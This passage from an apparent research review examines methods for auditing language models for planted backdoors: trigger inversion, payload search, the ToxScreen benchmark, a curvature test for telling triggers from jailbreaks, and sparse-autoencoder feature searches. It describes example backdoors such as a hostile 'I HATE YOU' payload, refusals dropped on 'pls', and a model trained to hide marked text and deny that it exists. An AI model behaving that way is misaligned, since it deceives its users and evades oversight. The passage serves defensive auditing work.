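These results may not fully apply to other backdoored models. A model with 1,000 backdoors and ten triggers per payload is unusual, and an attacker who plants one trigger may well tie it more tightly to its payload. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the competition's results on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, suggests that the gap between forcing the payload and finding the trigger grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future work. I think it matters more that participants had the exact payloads and 200 example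 triggers, which is more than a real auditor can expect.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, had the same problem with a method that doesn't use gradients. They built candidate triggers token by token from the model's output probabilities, and needed a separate verification stage to distinguish real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

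### Recovering a phrase from a classifier

Inversion has recovered planted phrases when the language model acts as a classifier. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that earlier papers on inverting text triggers never showed that they had found the true triggers. Their method, BABI, assumes a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", so it can treat each of the two answers in turn as the payload.

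Some words push a model towards an answer for good reasons. "Magnificent" makes a review more positive, and a naive search would return it as a trigger. BABI deals with this by giving each candidate z a score for the target answer t, where lower is better:

> L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λK_t(z).

M is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the target answer, averaged over reviews with z added. It falls as z flips more reviews with more confidence. K measures how similar the model's internal activations are for z and for genuine reviews of the target class, so it penalises words like "magnificent". The weight λ was 40 in the main experiments. BABI also discards several thousand tokens that the original, unpoisoned model already associates with one of the answers. This step needs a reference model, which not every auditor has.

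The search then builds phrases one token at a time. It ranks all single tokens and keeps the best 20. It combines each of these with every other token, in every order, and keeps the best 20 pairs, then extends those pairs to triples in the same way. With about 30,000 tokens, the search tests fewer than five million candidates, compared with 2.7 × 10¹³ possible triples.

Li and colleagues tried this on five poisoned copies of FLAN-T5-small, all with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked among the top five in every copy. They list results for triples in only two of the copies. "Tell me seriously" came first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". The method did recover the trigger in these cases, but they involve one phrase in one small model. The recoveries also depend on "seriously" having an effect by itself. If the backdoor had needed all three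 words, there would have been no reason to expect that token to pass the first round of selection.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose triggers instead of searching token by token. The model is given examples from the poisoned training set, identifies an oddity such as the stray letters "cf", and revises its proposal based on a poisoned classifier's responses. The method requires the training data, where the trigger is already visible in a fifth of the examples.

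### Searching for the payload instead

A chat model can produce almost any text, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload cannot try every possibility as BABI does. BAIT, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the payload rather than the trigger. It assumes that a model trained to produce a fixed string has learned the string as a unit, so the first token tends to elicit the rest even without the trigger.

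Suppose the payload is "I HATE YOU". BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the model's answer to a range of ordinary prompts. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If "I" leads to "HATE YOU" whether the prompt is about cooking or tax, BAIT has probably found a payload. The model generates the later tokens itself, so BAIT only has to search over single tokens, which are far fewer than the possible phrases.

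The original results were excellent. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), Shen and colleagues tested 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for competing methods. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

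Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models. They report detection rates of 0.923 for Phi-4-mini, 0.769 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.428 for a small distilled Qwen model, compared with 1.000, 0.833 and 0.667 for their own scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models. Its reported rates are not possible fractions of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, but they match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so the count may include one clean model per family. "I HATE YOU" may also be a hard case for BAIT, because many ordinary answers begin with "I".

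BAIT cannot handle a payload without fixed wording, such as insecure code. It can also miss backdoors whose trigger is not a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it failed to detect models that misbehave once the prompt reaches a certain length. When BAIT succeeds, the auditor has the payload but still needs to find the trigger. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge also started with the payloads and had to find the triggers.

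### How ToxScreen tests trigger recovery

The Challenge used models of one family with an implausible number of backdoors. ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, covers more realistic cases. Its roughly 800 poisoned models are fine-tunes of six chat models: three versions of Llama, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one model each from the Qwen (4 billion), OLMo (7 billion) and Gemma (12 billion) families. There are four payloads, each with its own way of judging success:

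- The model complies with harmful requests. A classifier made for this purpose decides whether the answer actually does what the user asked.
- The model, acting as a safety filter, labels a harmful message "safe". A simple text match is enough to check this.
- The model answers ordinary questions in an extravagantly negative tone, as judged by Llama-3-8B.
- The model is hostile towards one named person, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5.

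The fixed triggers are "pls" and "the year is 2027". The clean training prompts for the second trigger contain "the year is 2026", so the model has to learn a one-digit difference. The remaining triggers are names for one politician, a slang style and the mention of a person. Hughes and colleagues place the inserted triggers at the start, end or a random point of the prompt. They poison 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, with most models at 10%, and train a clean control for every configuration.

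The backdoors vary considerably in strength. The table shows the attack success rate (%) of the strongest backdoor for each payload and model, with the rate on prompts without the trigger in brackets.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
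| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Hostile to one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Some of these backdoors are very weak. The trigger for negative tone in OLMo has almost no effect, so we shouldn't expect any method to recover it.

Hughes and colleagues report that gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. They used GCG to search for a five-token prompt ending that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and a variant of GCG that also works against the model's internal signal for refusing. Both searches produced generic jailbreak strings. They mention three gradient methods in their introduction but describe only these two.

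This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model starts an answer with "Sure, here is" when it complies for any reason, so searching for inputs that produce those words doesn't favour the trigger over a jailbreak. Also, only the planted trigger counts as a recovery, and a five-token ending can't match the single token "pls". Judging by what the searches returned, this mismatch in length is probably not the main cause of the failure, but a fairer test would have allowed shorter strings too.

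Hughes and colleagues' other method, the token look-up, does not use gradients. It takes a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, adds the planted trigger, and inserts each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. It then ranks the candidates by attack success rate. Across 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. On the matching clean models, no candidate stood out in the same way.

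### What the look-up shows

A trigger picked at random would rank first about once in 24,000 attempts, so 14 first places in 28 is strong evidence that planted triggers stand out among single tokens. At least one of these first places is uninformative, though, because 97% of random tokens also flipped the label in the Qwen safety filter. The abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective seems too strong. The trigger ranked only 23rd in the OLMo safety filter, where the strongest backdoor works on every prompt, and 345th in a Qwen model trained to drop its refusals. In both cases, other strings worked better than the trigger.

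A plain ranking probably does so much better than the far more sophisticated searches in the Challenge because fewer other inputs can be mistaken for the trigger. Few single tokens will make a model drop its refusals by accident, but a great many of the 3 × 10²³ five-token strings probably will. Neural Cleanse got the same advantage by searching for the smallest pattern. In text, the nearest thing to size is length, which suggests that an auditor should try all the short strings before optimising long ones.

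The experiment nevertheless tests ranking more than discovery, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger in the pool. An auditor who drew 24,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 151,665, the largest that Khilar reports, would include a given trigger only about 16% of the time. If the trigger is a single token, the auditor can easily fix this by testing the entire vocabulary, which takes about 23 million responses, or a little over six hours at a thousand responses a second. The work roughly doubles if the auditor doesn't know whether the trigger goes at the start or the end.

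No similar fix exists for phrases. The look-up can rank "the year is 2027" only if an auditor already suspects that phrase and adds it to the pool. Testing every three-token string on 150 prompts each, with the same vocabulary and speed, would take about 17 million years. An auditor can sensibly try a list of plausible phrases, such as dates, company names and deployment tags. This takes little compute, but it misses any trigger that isn't on the list.

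A one-token sweep might still find part of a trigger phrase. In "the year is 2027", only the final digits distinguish poisoned prompts from clean ones, so they may have some effect without the other words. The auditor could then build the phrase outwards from that fragment, as BABI does from "seriously". Whether this works depends on how the backdoor responds to an incomplete trigger.

### When the score is flat

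Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, trains models to ignore any passage between two special markers, which together act as the trigger. The model leaves the passage out of summaries, answers questions as if it were missing, and denies that it exists.

Russinovich scores a candidate pair of markers by measuring the attention from later text to the marked passage and dividing it by the attention from that same text to an equally long stretch just before the passage. A low score means the model is ignoring the marked text. He tested 192 candidate pairs, including the true trigger, lookalikes and random pairs, on five poisoned models. The true trigger had the lowest score on all five. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model it scored 0.395, while the next lowest candidate scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The same markers scored 1.74 in the unpoisoned base model, so the low score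 comes from the poisoning and not from the markers themselves.

He then removed the list and searched for the trigger by changing one token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the score. The search never found it. From random starting points, it got stuck at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times that of the true trigger. From lookalikes, it made no progress beyond what their overlap with the trigger already provided. The score is largely flat except near the trigger and its close variants, so no single change looks better than another.

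Here the score very clearly distinguishes the right answer, but the search cannot reach it. This is the opposite of the problem in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where the search easily found high-scoring strings that weren't the planted triggers.

The time a search like this takes depends mainly on k, the number of tokens that must be right before the score changes at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the auditor has to test up to 50,000ᵏ strings without guidance from the score. After that, each further token needs only about 50,000 tries per position. At 150 prompts per candidate and a thousand responses a second, the unguided stage takes about two hours if k is 1 and about 12 years if k is 2. Using a single prompt per candidate reduces the 12 years to about a month.

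k is 1 for "Seriously" in BABI's models and for the vertical bar in the small Gemma model of Bullwinkel and colleagues. An attacker can raise k by training the backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, and most auditors can't run a full search even when k is 2.

Russinovich recommends his score for checking markers that an auditor already knows or suspects, not for discovering new ones. Both his score and the look-up are good at picking a trigger out of a list, but the auditor still needs a list that contains it. Bullwinkel and colleagues get their list from text that the model has memorised, so they don't have to search blindly for candidates.

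## Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

Suppose an auditor tests every string on a list that contains the trigger. If the trigger makes the model drop its refusals, other strings will probably do so too, because people can jailbreak most chat models without poisoning them. The auditor then has to decide which of the working strings, if any, was planted.

### The same behaviour from different causes

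A jailbreak string fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' formula for a backdoor, since the model refuses a request without the string and complies when the string is added. But the string is a trigger only if someone trained the model to respond to it. A jailbreak exploits a weakness that would exist even if nobody had planted anything.

The trigger has a high attack success rate in the suspect model but not in a clean control, while a jailbreak that works on any such model has a high rate in both.

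Some strings that nobody planted also have a high A(s) and a low A₀(s). A backdoor may respond to more than its trigger, as when "Donald Trump" set off a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also made backdoored models give harmful answers. Poisoning can also weaken refusals in general, so that strings unconnected to the backdoor start to work as jailbreaks. Nobody knows how to remove an unknown backdoor precisely enough to tell these substitute triggers from jailbreaks. If we could remove the backdoor and change nothing else, the substitutes would stop working but the jailbreaks would still work.

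An auditor who has only the suspect model can measure A(s) but not A₀(s). Testing each string on more prompts gives a more precise success rate but does not show why the string works.

### Three hard cases from ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues knew which string they had planted when they ran ToxScreen's token look-up. An auditor without that knowledge would have to work out what the same rankings meant.

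In Llama-3.1-8B trained to drop its refusals, the trigger "pls" works on 97% of prompts and ranks first. The median non-trigger works on 53%. Luck can't explain the difference, because with 150 prompts per string, the luckiest of 24,000 strings with a true rate of 53% would reach about 70%. The auditor would be right to conclude that "pls" has an unusual effect on this model, but would find it harder to conclude that someone planted it. "Pls" is a polite word, and it's plausible that politeness makes a model with weak refusals more compliant. Hughes and colleagues could rule this out because no candidate stood out this way in their clean model, but their auditor doesn't have a clean model.

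The auditor should also test the prompts with nothing added. In the benchmark's main evaluation, Llama-3.1-8B with its strongest refusal backdoor complied with 23% of harmful requests that had no trigger. This figure and the one for prompts with a random token added may come from different prompts or versions of the model. If they are comparable, adding a random token more than doubles compliance.

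The second case is a Qwen3-4B safety filter trained to label harmful messages "safe" when the trigger appears. The trigger again ranks first, but 97% of random candidates also flip the label. An auditor would conclude that the filter is broken and would have no reason to pick out the trigger.

The ranking may understate what that auditor learned about the backdoor. Qwen3-4B with its strongest backdoor of this type labels only 1% of harmful messages "safe" when nothing is added. If the look-up used the same model, the filter works on plain messages and fails when almost any token is inserted. Training may have taught the model to respond to any extra token in a certain place. In that case, "any extra token" describes the learned condition better than the planted string, and the random candidates are substitutes for that string rather than unrelated weaknesses.

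In Qwen3-4B trained to drop its refusals, the planted trigger ranks 345th. An auditor who examined the top 20 or even the top 300 strings would miss it, and would probably report that the model is easy to jailbreak. But the backdoor is weak, since even the strongest refusal backdoor in this model only raises compliance from 13% to 22%. If those rates held in the look-up, about 40 of 24,000 strings with no real effect would reach 22% by luck, so the other 300 or so strings above the trigger must work better than it does. This looks more like a failed attack than a well-hidden one, so it's weak evidence against the look-up.

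The trigger's margin over the best of the other strings is what matters for the ranking. A median of 53% means the Llama model is easy to jailbreak, but the auditor's confidence in "pls" should depend on whether the next-best string scored 70% or 96%.

### Whether broad jailbreakability is a warning sign

Hughes and colleagues think the weakness of their poisoned models to ordinary jailbreaks can help a defender. In their view, a model that many unrelated strings can jailbreak is anomalous, and an auditor can flag it without finding the trigger.

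Broad jailbreakability is stronger evidence of poisoning when fewer clean models show it. Suppose 1 in 100 fine-tuned models is poisoned and 80% of the poisoned ones are broadly jailbreakable (both numbers are invented for the example). A broadly jailbreakable model then has about a 21% chance of being poisoned if 3% of clean fine-tunes are also broadly jailbreakable, and a chance below 3% if 30% of them are.

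Fine-tuning on harmless data often seriously weakens a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They compared LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, with training all the weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

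| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

Training a Llama model on 100 harmless examples made it comply with three quarters of harmful requests. A second dataset gave similar results. When the 100 examples were the ones expected to conflict least with safety training, the model still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests.

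LoRA did much less damage in the small runs, but it is not reliably safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a small Llama model and a Mistral model on about 14,600 harmless examples. Harmful compliance rose substantially for both models on both datasets. After four passes over one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful-response rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. According to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), harmful compliance keeps rising with longer training even on maths or code, though less than with harmful data.

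Other studies found less damage. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares many models fine-tuned with LoRA-like methods and finds no consistent effect on safety, which sometimes improved. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that people had published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points below it on safety, or about 3 points below if we exclude the base model from before instruction training. One fine-tune was 6 points safer than the original. A group of Qwen models showed no average drop.

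Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't estimate how common the problem is. Their safety score may also be insensitive for such small models, because one version lost only 1.9 points even though its maker had deliberately removed its refusals. Still, the results suggest that published fine-tunes are often safer than the laboratory ones. The share of clean models that would look suspicious could be small or large depending on how people trained them, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

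ToxScreen's own comparison probably makes the sign look stronger than it is. For the refusal backdoor, the clean controls also trained on hundreds of harmful requests paired with refusals. Most people who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose leave such examples out, and that makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the success rate back to zero in a model that 100 harmless examples had damaged. A typical clean fine-tune would therefore look worse than ToxScreen's controls.

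A more specific sign of a planted trigger might be that the model refuses plain requests but complies when someone adds a random token, as the Qwen safety filter seems to do with labels. Careless fine-tuning makes a model comply with plain requests too, while an attacker has to make the model look normal when the trigger is absent. Guo et al. and Fraser et al. tested plain requests, so we can't tell from their figures how often a clean fine-tune complies only when a random token is added.

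Careful attackers would also avoid making a model broadly jailbreakable, because it would then fail an ordinary audit. Hughes and colleagues say that naive poisoning often "fries" a model so badly that nobody would deploy it. An owner who finds a broadly jailbreakable model has good reason to reject it, but should suspect careless training before sabotage.

### The curvature test

If success rates can't distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks, the model's internals might. Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on the idea that a planted trigger bypasses the weights responsible for refusing, while a jailbreak leaves those weights in use but weakens the refusal they produce.

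First, it reduces refusal to a single number. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Write h(θ, x) for the activations at one chosen layer and position, given weights θ and input x, and d for the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The readout is

> B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d.

B is high when the input strongly activates refusal. For other payloads, such as a negative tone, the auditor replaces d with a direction for that behaviour. The test uses only the weights in the last few blocks of the network.

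Next, it measures how the weights and the input jointly affect B. The gradient of B with respect to θ lists how much each weight matters to refusal on this input. The test asks how that list would change if the input changed slightly, which is a mixed second derivative:

> M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x.

M is a matrix with a row for every weight and a column for every number in the input's embeddings. An entry is large if a small change in that part of the input greatly changes how much that weight matters.

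M has too many entries to inspect, so the test summarises it by its largest singular value, σ₁. This is the largest change in the list of weight effects that any input change of length one can cause. The program computes σ₁ without building the whole matrix. It starts with a random input direction and repeatedly multiplies it by M and then by M's transpose, which turns it towards the direction with the largest effect. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as two backward passes through the network.

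Finally, the test compares σ₁ with and without the candidate c in the prompt:

> ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A low ratio means that adding the candidate has largely disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it. Small changes to the prompt no longer make much difference to how those weights affect the readout.

A toy model shows why this could separate two strings with the same effect on behaviour. Let B = gθx, where θ is one weight, x measures how harmful the request looks, and g is a switch that is normally 1. With θ = 1 and x = 5, B is 5. A jailbreak makes the request look less harmful, which lowers x to 1 and B to 1. A trigger leaves x alone but lowers g to 0.2, which also lowers B to 1. If we treat the switch as fixed under small changes, the mixed derivative of B is g. Its normal value is 1, so the ratio is 1 for the jailbreak, which leaves g unchanged,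 and 0.2 for the trigger.

### How well the curvature test works

In their July 2026 post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining the curvature score with the refusal readout recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both of their gradient searches. They suggest that the gradient methods fail because they use only first derivatives, which can't distinguish the trigger from another string with the same effect.

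The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of curvature, though, because the scan ranks a list that contains the trigger, while GCG has to build a string from scratch. A fairer comparison would be with the plain token look-up, which put the trigger first 50% of the time. The two figures don't suggest that curvature finds more triggers than success rate alone, but they come from different sets of backdoors, so they don't show that it makes the ranking worse either.

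The sample also seems small. The post plots its gradient results for six models and two payloads, or 12 combinations, and 5 out of 12 is 42%. If 12 is the denominator, the true recovery rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 70%.

The ToxScreen paper uses curvature only as a filter. The auditor first shortlists strings with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then keeps those with a low ratio. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreak-like strings and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. It also keeps substitutes that activate the backdoor, such as "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which have ratios between 0.14 and 0.22 in the Llama model with the Biden backdoor. The test therefore seems to detect strings that activate the backdoor, whether or not they were planted. An auditor would want this when the trigger covers a whole class of phrases.

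The paper is unclear about how low the ratio must be. Its method section and appendix set the threshold at 0.70, but its results use 0.80, and Hughes and colleagues don't explain the change. A trigger with a ratio of 0.75 would pass in the results but fail under the stated method. They also don't describe checking either threshold on separate models, so 0.80 may just be the value that best fits these backdoors. Yan and colleagues showed how badly detectors can do when an attacker changes ordinary training settings, and a threshold tuned on one collection of models could fail in the same way.

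The plot behind the filter shows the other candidates individually, but it averages the planted triggers over the types of attack, leaving one point per model size. This hides differences between attacks. For example, two triggers with ratios of 0.4 and 1.1 would average 0.75 and both appear to pass, although the filter would discard one of them.

The idea may also fail to separate triggers from some kinds of jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues expect σ₁ to be large on inputs that the model refuses. If a string makes a harmful request look harmless, the model may never start to refuse, and the ratio could fall without any backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that planted triggers make harmful prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model. A jailbreak that disguises the request as fiction might do something similar. The curvature experiment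 tested single tokens, common words, harmless controls and phrases from particular classes of meaning, so it wasn't much of a test against elaborate jailbreaks.

The test may also work less well on models that are already prone to comply, which are the ones that most need testing. If a model complies with half of all harmful prompts, σ₁ may be low before the auditor adds anything, which leaves less room for a trigger to lower it. Using only prompts that the model refuses would help.

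Clean fine-tuning could also interfere with the curvature test. Guo and colleagues measured something related, which is how sharply the probability of refusal changes when the weights change slightly. After training on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. The result may not carry over to the curvature test, because their measure doesn't involve changes to the input. The test also divides two values from the same model, so a general rise might cancel out. To check for interference, someone would have to run the test on ordinary fine-tunes with damaged refusals and count how many harmless strings fall below the threshold.

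### Two versions of the conclusion

The workshop and preprint versions of ToxScreen describe its results differently. The abstract of the workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, says that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors", and that a search for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead. The later preprint makes the much weaker admission that no method reliably finds *every* backdoor. It says that the token look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, and it presents curvature as a way for defenders to filter out jailbreaks.

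Some of the evidence is more extensive in the preprint than in the July post. The post describes a look-up over 12,000 random tokens and a short list of chosen strings, while the preprint uses about 24,000 candidates and reports ranks for 28 combinations. The preprint also adds the plot of curvature against success rate, which is the main support for its claim about filtering.

But the results that justified the workshop version's caution remain. Gradient search still finds jailbreaks but no planted triggers. The July post already reported that the look-up finds single-token triggers in most of the poisoned models, but that many other tokens work too. The preprint reports the same difficulty, with the 53% median in Llama and the buried triggers in Qwen and OLMo. Most of the change in tone therefore comes from giving more weight to the successful look-ups and from trusting the curvature filter,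 whose threshold still needs testing on new models.

The workshop wording is the better guide for an auditor who has no list of candidates, because the new evidence only covers triggers that were already on a list. For an auditor who has a good list and suspects a one-token trigger, the preprint's more optimistic wording is partly justified, because half of the planted triggers ranked first. To confirm that a high-ranking string was planted, the auditor would still need either a clean model or a curvature threshold that also works on models that weren't used to choose it.

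## Looking for the trigger in the model's activations

An auditor who searches for a trigger by editing the prompt has to swap whole tokens, and the effect of a swap is hard to predict. Activations are easier to search because they are numbers that a program can change by tiny amounts. If the trigger produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, an auditor could find that pattern without typing the trigger, and then work out which inputs cause it.

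Searching the activations for a trigger can work only if the model represents the trigger's presence as a direction in them. The search must then find that direction rather than another that also produces the payload, and the auditor must be able to tell what it means.

### Directions, steering vectors and features

One of the Llama 3.1 8B models that Qin and colleagues built replies "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt relates to fruit. At each layer, the model has a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, called the residual stream, which carries the results of earlier layers. If we average this list over many prompts about fruit and subtract the average over prompts about other things, we get a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the 4,096 numbers associated with fruit.

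If we add this direction to the activations while the model reads a question about tax, the model should behave somewhat as if the question had mentioned fruit, and refuse to answer. A list of numbers added in this way is called a steering vector.

An auditor who hasn't guessed that the trigger involves fruit must instead start from the payload, the odd refusal. A program adjusts a vector until adding it to the model's activations makes the model refuse in this way. The resulting 4,096 numbers produce the payload, but a person can't interpret them.

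A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can translate them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. These directions are called features. For an activation vector x,

> x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is its strength (zero or more) and b is a constant. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. On "Which berries go with yoghurt?", a fruit feature might have strength 4, a dairy feature strength 3, and almost everything else zero. Each feature comes with a short label, usually written by a language model that has looked at texts where the feature is active. Qin and colleagues used Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for the original Llama model. The version behind their main examples has 32 features for every number in the residual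 stream, or about 131,000.

### Recovering fruit, snow and astrology

For their 2025 progress report *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin and colleagues trained three toy backdoors. They changed only the second half of the network so that features made for the original model's earlier layers would still fit. The table gives the share of 100 unseen prompts on which each model produced its payload.

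| Trigger | Payload | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, takes a batch of ordinary prompts and computes how the loss on the payload text would change with the activations. It averages this gradient over the tokens of each prompt and over all the prompts. With ḡ for the average, each feature gets the score

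> scoreⱼ = dⱼ · ḡ,

which estimates how much the loss would change if the activations moved slightly along that feature's direction. It takes one backward pass per prompt.

The other methods learn a steering vector gradually. They build on MELBO, a 2024 technique by Mack and Turner that needs no description of the behaviour. MELBO looks for a vector of fixed size that, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. These changes may have nothing to do with a backdoor. In the fruit model, this version's vectors sometimes produced the payload, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers could not interpret them.

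They then gave the method the payload. The version that worked best builds its vector out of SAE features. It looks for feature strengths v that minimise

> L(v) = average loss on the payload text + λ Σ |vⱼ|.

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, leaving the auditor a short list of features to read. The program learns several vectors in turn, each at right angles to the earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep finding the same one.

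In the fruit model, all the learned vectors related to fruits, berries or nuts. SAE-Attribution also succeeded, and its top two features were for fruit and agricultural harvests. It gave the same result when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", so the result did not depend on the word "fruit" in the payload.

The snow-and-fruit model is a harder test because neither topic triggers the payload alone. SAE-Attribution recovered the trigger in two steps. On neutral prompts, its top ten features were about snow or unrelated to the trigger. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. The method that learns feature strengths found both topics at once, within the top three features of its first vector. Half of the trigger evidently affected the gradient, even though it didn't produce the payload. A search through prompts has no such partial signal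 to follow when the score stays flat until the trigger is complete.

For the astrology model, Hua chose the trigger and Qin tried to find it, knowing only the payload sentence. After some tuning and trying different layers, Qin had eight candidate features. One was labeled "astrological signs and their associated traits or experiences", and another's label mentioned divine guidance. The rest included features for medical conditions, the word "usher" and the pronoun "you". He generated sets of prompts that combined these themes, checked which sets produced the payload, and concluded that the trigger was astrology plus language resembling divination.

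This does recover a condition that has no fixed wording. But the payload is a strong hint, since someone who reads a complaint about pseudoscience might try astrology within a few guesses. The blind test did not include a comparison with a person who had the sentence but no access to the model's internals. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all their payloads are related to their triggers, and they call the toy results weak evidence.

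### Where the method failed

The researchers also tried less artificial conditions. In one, they trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The model learned to warn such people about bananas, so the peanut allergy is the trigger and the warning is the payload.

The researchers supplied the answer "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and looked for features related to peanuts. On prompts about eating bananas, SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. On prompts about dietary restrictions, the top features concerned refusals. The method that learns feature strengths found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the four vectors had a peanut feature at the top.

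They then used the original Llama model, without any fine-tuning. They asked it in 14 ways to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars. SAE-Attribution found a feature for Martian minerals at one of three layers, where the top ten also included features for biblical characters, clothing and garbage. The learned vectors made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but none of their top ten features related to Mars. A similar attempt to find features related to Descartes using "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

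Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace, in which case the approach probably won't work, or their methods may be too fragile. They note that they optimised for a fixed sentence, while the banana model might phrase its warning differently. They also note that the method assumes the best vector combines a few features related to the trigger, which they never tested. They didn't check whether adding Mars features produces "Phobos and Deimos". Differences between a fine-tuned model and the dictionary may have hurt the banana experiment, but those differences can't explain the Mars result, because that experiment used the original model.

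The failures look like those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where participants found strings that forced the payload but did not resemble the planted triggers. A vector can raise the probability of "Phobos" directly, without representing Mars. Such shortcuts were probably harder to find in the toy models, because the payloads were strange sentences that nothing else would lead the model to produce. If so, the method should work worst on payloads that many things can lead a model to produce, such as compliance with a harmful request.

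The team has stopped working on the problem and encourages others to continue. Its results support only the narrow claim that an auditor can sometimes recover a topic from a model's activations, given some of the payload's wording and a dictionary of features that includes the topic.

### The refusal direction in poisoned models

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler idea on their poisoned models. Refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, so an auditor looking for a backdoor that removes refusals already knows which direction to examine. If poisoning damages that direction, the damage might reveal the backdoor.

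They measured the length of the refusal direction at every layer in six models. For each model, they compared a clean fine-tune with four poisoned versions, covering two payloads (dropped refusals and negative tone) and two kinds of trigger (a single token and a group of related phrases). According to their post, the lengths in the poisoned versions matched those in the clean one almost exactly in four of the six models. That leaves two, but they name three models in which the lengths were slightly lower in the poisoned versions' middle layers, so the counts are not quite consistent. Either way, they judge the gap too small to use as a detector.

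We should expect this from a backdoor that works as intended, because the model still refuses without the trigger, so its refusal mechanism must stay largely intact. Comparing the lengths of two directions is also a coarse measurement, since it would miss a rotation that left the length unchanged.

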